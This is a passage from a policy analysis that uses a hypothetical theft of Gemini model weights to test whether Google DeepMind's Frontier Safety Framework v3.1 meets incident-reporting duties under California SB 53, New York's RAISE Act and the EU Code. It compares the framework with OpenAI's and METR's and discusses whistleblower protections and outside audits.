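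| Mon 12 April | Google files its initial report | EU, 4 weeks for an update: ends Mon 10 May | Who writes the updates? |
| Thu 6 May | The attack injures the worker | None, because Google doesn't know about it | Nothing yet |
| Tue 11 May, 9 a.m. | The analyst connects the theft to the injury | New York, 72 hours: ends Fri 14 May, 9 a.m. EU, 5 days for the attack: ends Sun 16 May. California, 15 days, and EU, 15 days for the injury: both end Wed 26 May | Does the company know what its analyst knows? Who files in each place? |
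| Wed 12 May, 2 p.m. | The analyst finds the plans for a second attack | California and New York, 24 hours: ends Thu 13 May, 2 p.m. | Which authority should Google warn? |
| Mon 17 May | The lawyers conclude that this is a critical safety incident | None, on the safest reading. Google might argue that California's 15 days start here and end Tue 1 June | Is this a critical safety incident? |

To meet every deadline, Google would have to send six notices to four authorities within 51 days of the alert. Version 3.1 of the framework does not assign any of the decisions in the right-hand column to a person, team or committee. The closest provision applies only if the model has reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL). Google then promises to send a rewritten safety case to "the appropriate governance function", which would review the argument that the model is safe rather than decide whether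 to notify the EU.

### The decisions one by one

On Monday morning the engineer has to work out whether the alert came from a theft or a misconfigured backup. The EU's five-day deadline starts at reasonable suspicion, so if the alert was clear enough to raise it, two days will have passed before anyone confirms the theft. Google's security staff surely have instructions for such alerts. But the Frontier Safety Framework defines security mitigations as measures intended to prevent unauthorized actors from taking or altering the weights. It lists round-the-clock incident response as an example but doesn't otherwise describe what happens when prevention fails.

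Once staff have confirmed the theft, Google needs someone to write to the AI Office and someone to consider warning other governments. Section 5.2 of the framework might support such a warning if the model had reached a CCL, but it sets no deadline and assigns nobody to send it. A warning would do the most good in the following month, when the thieves have the model but have not used it. During that month, Google has to notify only the AI Office, because neither California nor New York requires a report yet.

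On 11 May the analyst knows enough to start four deadlines but probably doesn't know that any of them exist. Google could question whether the theft "results in" the worker's injury, since skilled attackers might have succeeded without Gemini. In New York, Google needs only a reasonable belief, and finding the stolen weights on the attackers' own server would surely support one.

The question is harder if the facts are spread across the company. The analyst might have seen the records of the break-in but not the news about the worker, while a colleague in Brussels read the news without knowing that Gemini was involved. Neither has grounds for a reasonable belief, but the company arguably does. The RAISE Act doesn't specify whether to combine their knowledge. The question would matter less if staff had to report every suspected misuse of stolen weights to the same team.

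The plans for a second attack raise the problem of whom to warn. Both states require Google to warn an authority appropriate to the incident, such as a police force with jurisdiction. For a factory in Belgium that probably means the Belgian police, so two American statutes could oblige Google to find the right Belgian officer by Thursday afternoon. The phrase "appropriate government authorities" in section 5.2 would not help an employee work out whom to contact.

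Google's lawyers finish their review in less than a week, which is quick for a legal question of this kind. But if Google's practice is to file nothing until then, it will have missed New York's deadline by three days and the EU's deadline for the attack by one day. To meet both deadlines, it would have to let someone file before the lawyers agree on what happened, and an employee is unlikely to risk that without written authority.

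### Is version 3.1 Google's SB 53 framework?

The Frontier Safety Framework matters more here if it is also the document that California requires. Since 1 January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish a framework covering ten topics, including "identifying and responding to critical safety incidents". Google doesn't appear to have said publicly which document it uses to comply.

The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that no separate compliance document seems to exist. Google's April 2026 changes to the framework also fit California's SB 53. Version 3.1 added passages on incidents and governance, which are consecutive items on the statute's list. The review also notes that the new text refers to "Google" where earlier versions had "Google DeepMind", which would make sense in a document meant to bind the company. In a footnote, Google DeepMind links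 to the page where Anthropic describes its SB 53 framework.

However, version 3.1 does not mention SB 53 or use the terms "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident". The law requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days, but Google DeepMind's list of six changes in version 3.1 gives a reason for only one.

Still, version 3.1 is almost certainly the framework Google uses to comply with SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish their frameworks "clearly and conspicuously", so Google would probably be breaking it already if it were relying on another document that nobody outside the company had noticed. Google may have given the AI Office a longer text, since the EU's Code lets companies publish only a summary, but an unpublished text would not meet California's requirement.

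### Does it describe enough?

Google could defend the framework by pointing to passages scattered through it. The framework says that Google identifies incidents through monitoring after release, and it lists "monitoring and escalation" and auditing among the possible safeguards for AI research and misalignment risks. It also says that Google responds by moderating accounts, fixing jailbreaks, revising safeguards and risk assessments, and escalating problems internally. Together, these passages amount to an approach, though a very general one.

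The bill's history also helps Google. The legislature dropped a proposed requirement that developers describe whom they would notify and when, and Google could argue that a court should not restore it.

The Frontier Safety Framework's scattered passages contain little about some of the incidents that SB 53 defines. On catastrophes caused by a released model, they at least state that Google monitors its models and may revise their safeguards. On theft of weights, they deal almost entirely with prevention. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, and its findings state that not all developers' voluntary reporting is consistent and sufficient. The framework's description would fit almost any software company with a monitoring team, so it does little to make reporting more consistent or sufficient.

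SB 53 lets a developer redact its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The developer must describe what kind of material it has removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full text for five years. Google DeepMind marks no redactions in version 3.1. If Google said it had a fuller procedure but kept it confidential for security reasons, it would therefore have to argue that the procedure was never part of the framework. That argument works only if the published text is adequate without it.

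A framework should also make commitments specific enough that a breach can be identified, because California can penalize a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. If the engineer's alert had sat unread for a month, Google would probably have missed the EU's deadline, but California's attorney general would struggle to find a sentence in version 3.1 that Google had violated. The framework says that Google "strives" to learn from incidents, "may" update its assessments and "aims" to tell governments.

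The exception is section 4.1, which states as a fact that Google has clearly defined and allocated responsibilities for assessing and mitigating risks. If an investigation of the theft showed that nobody knew who was in charge, the attorney general could call this claim a materially false or misleading statement about how Google manages catastrophic risk. Google could reply that the claim covers assessing and mitigating risks, not filing reports, or that it made the claim reasonably and in good faith. Even so, the three sentences on governance may leave Google more open to such an accusation than any other part of the document.

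Version 3.1 probably satisfies SB 53's duty to describe an "approach" to incidents, though only narrowly. It would probably not satisfy New York's law, which requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" incidents. A reader of version 3.1 could not work out what Google would do on any of the dates in the table.

Google has little time to fix this. It promises to review the framework at least once a year, so the next review is due by April 2027, but New York's requirement applies from 1 January 2027. Google usually publishes a new version every seven to nine months, and at that pace the next would appear between mid-November 2026 and mid-January 2027.

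### What OpenAI, Anthropic and METR have written

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* gives a fuller description, with a separate section on critical safety incidents. OpenAI says the document is both its framework for SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's Code.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) goes further and includes commitments to report within fixed numbers of days. METR, a research group, wrote it for a hypothetical developer and released it into the public domain. Readers could easily mistake it for one company's policy because it is written in a company's voice ("we commit to"), but it binds only companies that adopt it.

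| | Google, version 3.1 | OpenAI | METR's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company finds incidents | Monitoring after release | Automated monitoring, staff, users, regulators, the press, and reviews of activity on and off its platform | Police and media reports, social media, research papers, incident databases and its own monitoring |
| What happens next | Google may revise safeguards and risk assessments | Staff assess severity, notify internal teams, contain the incident and find its root cause | The company may disable accounts, restrict the model or work with the police |
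| Who is in charge | Not specified | Unnamed response teams | The head of research or product, or a manager they designate |
| Reports to authorities | "Reporting" appears once, as an option | OpenAI checks its legal duties and reports "within the required deadlines" | To the AI Office and Cal OES, among others |
| Deadlines written out | None | None | 24 hours, or 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |

If the theft had happened at OpenAI, outsiders could at least have learned from OpenAI's framework which plans applied. OpenAI has one response plan for AI safety incidents and another for cybersecurity incidents, and it checks each safety incident against the legal criteria for reporting. It also names OpenAI OpCo LLC as the company responsible for complying with SB 53 and OpenAI Ireland Limited as the one responsible for complying with the EU's Code. Google could make clear who files by adding two similar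 sentences to its own framework.

OpenAI's text also does not specify who decides that an incident is reportable or how soon they must decide, so the lawyers' review could delay a report there too. Its definition of systemic risk contains an error as well, because it mentions risks of more than 50 "fatalities", whereas SB 53 counts deaths and serious injuries together. The word "including" keeps the definition open, but staff who relied on the number could miss a case. This is another reason to publish details, since outsiders can correct a definition only if they can read it.

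A plan does not guarantee that staff will act on it in time. OpenAI already had escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call rotations when the Future of Life Institute published a description of its arrangements in November 2025. Eight months later, OpenAI was still slow to connect the Hugging Face break-in to its own tests. The institute found no information on a serious incident reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Version 3.1 of the Frontier Safety Framework, published later, would add little to that entry.

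Google's Frontier Safety Framework doesn't specify where an engineer should report a safety concern, though Google may well do so internally. Among its voluntary commitments, Anthropic lists three ways for staff to raise concerns: an emergency alert system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for suggesting improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic complies with SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it says covers how it responds to safety incidents, among other things.

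The GovAI reviewer prefers a single framework. One framework is easier to follow, and a company with two can put its ambitions in the one that regulators cannot enforce. But OpenAI seems to have addressed incidents directly because it wrote a document specifically to meet the law. Google could get the same benefit by adding a section to its existing framework.

METR's example is the most useful model for such a section, although it needs work, and METR doesn't consider it state-of-the-art. The August 2025 version followed the EU's Code. In November 2025, METR added Cal OES as a recipient, the 24-hour warning, and a 15-day deadline for deception. The example does not include New York's 72-hour deadline, which became law in its present form in March 2026.

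Copying it could also commit a company to more than the law requires. Under METR's example, a company must report a theft of weights to the "relevant authorities", including Cal OES, within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt. If Google adopted that wording, California could penalize it for failing to report the April theft, even though SB 53 alone would not require a report until the injury. Google's lawyers would probably advise against the wording for that reason. But it would be considerably better for the public, because Cal OES would learn of the theft about a month before the attack in Ghent.

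### How a missed report could come to light

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the advocacy group ARI, argues that California has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, and that enforcement will probably depend on the media, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The same problem applies to the duty to report. If Google sends nothing to California or New York after the injury, neither state's agency has an obvious reason to ask for a report.

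A journalist could not settle the matter by requesting the records. California exempts incident reports from its public-records law, and New York also exempts the copies its office passes to other government bodies. California's legislature explained that the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep the contents secret, particularly while thieves still have the weights, but a weaker one for refusing to say whether a company has filed. Neither act explicitly forbids officials to say so, yet Cal OES avoided the question at the August 2026 hearing.

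The yearly summaries will reveal a little more. Cal OES must produce its first from 1 January 2027, covering the incidents it has reviewed so far. Even a total would be new information, since the public doesn't know whether any developer has filed. An incident from May 2027 would not appear until the next summary, due in 2028, when New York's first is also due. If New York's summary counted a theft of model weights that led to an injury and California's counted none, a reader might suspect that a developer had failed to file in California. But anonymous totals may be too vague for that comparison, and an incident that a company reported to neither state would not appear in either summary.

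New York's shorter deadline makes it harder for a company to file in only one state without being noticed. In the Ghent case, New York's office would receive Google's report 12 days before California's deadline and could pass it to Californian officials. If Cal OES had received nothing by 26 May, those officials would know to ask Google.

Outsiders can also file reports. The security company that sent Google the attackers' files could describe the incident on Cal OES's public portal and, from 2027, report it in New York. Cal OES might then notice that it had a report of the attack from an outsider but none from Google. However, Cal OES does not have to review reports from the public, and few outsiders would have evidence as good as a copy of the weights. The factory's managers, for example, might know only that somebody had hacked their boiler.

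### What an employee could disclose

The analyst is best placed to expose a missed report. If her work on incident risk makes her a covered employee, SB 53's whistleblower chapter protects her when she reasonably believes that Google has broken the act. Failing to report the Ghent injury would break the act.

The chapter protects disclosures to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate. It does not mention journalists or, more surprisingly, Cal OES. An analyst who filed the missing report herself on Cal OES's public portal might therefore have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in force. That law is also available to employees whose jobs don't qualify them for the chapter's protection.

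If Google punished her for going to the attorney general, she would have a good chance in court. She would need to show only that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the punishment. Google would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. The court could order temporary relief during the case and award her lawyers' fees if she won.

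She could also raise her concern internally. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous channel for doing so and send whoever raised the concern monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, they must share the disclosures and their responses with officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. Directors could therefore learn that Google had failed to file a report, but probably too late to prevent the failure, since all the initial deadlines in the Ghent case expire within 15 days of the analyst's discovery.

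These protections cover employees but do not mention contractors. An analyst at Google DeepMind's London headquarters might not be able to use California's Labor Code, and an analyst in New York would have to seek protection under laws other than the RAISE Act. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish anonymized, aggregated information about employees' reports each year, which may give the public some idea of how often employees come forward.

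### What an outside auditor could check

An auditor could find a missed report without anyone having to take a risk, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a company to hire an auditor. Both require large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. Version 3.1 of Google's framework does not commit the company to an outside audit of how it handles incidents. In METR's example, though, the company uses independent experts or auditors, who may check whether it is complying with its framework and applicable regulations.

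An auditor with access to Google's internal alerts could trace how the company handled the 5 April alert and ask for the receipt from each authority. They could also check whether the engineer, the analyst and the lawyers all understood who was supposed to file, which would test section 4.1 of the framework far better than reading it.

How much an audit helped would depend on the auditors' instructions. An audit limited to cybersecurity controls or test results could miss Google's failure to file a required report, and the authorities would learn nothing from an audit if its findings went only to Google's management.
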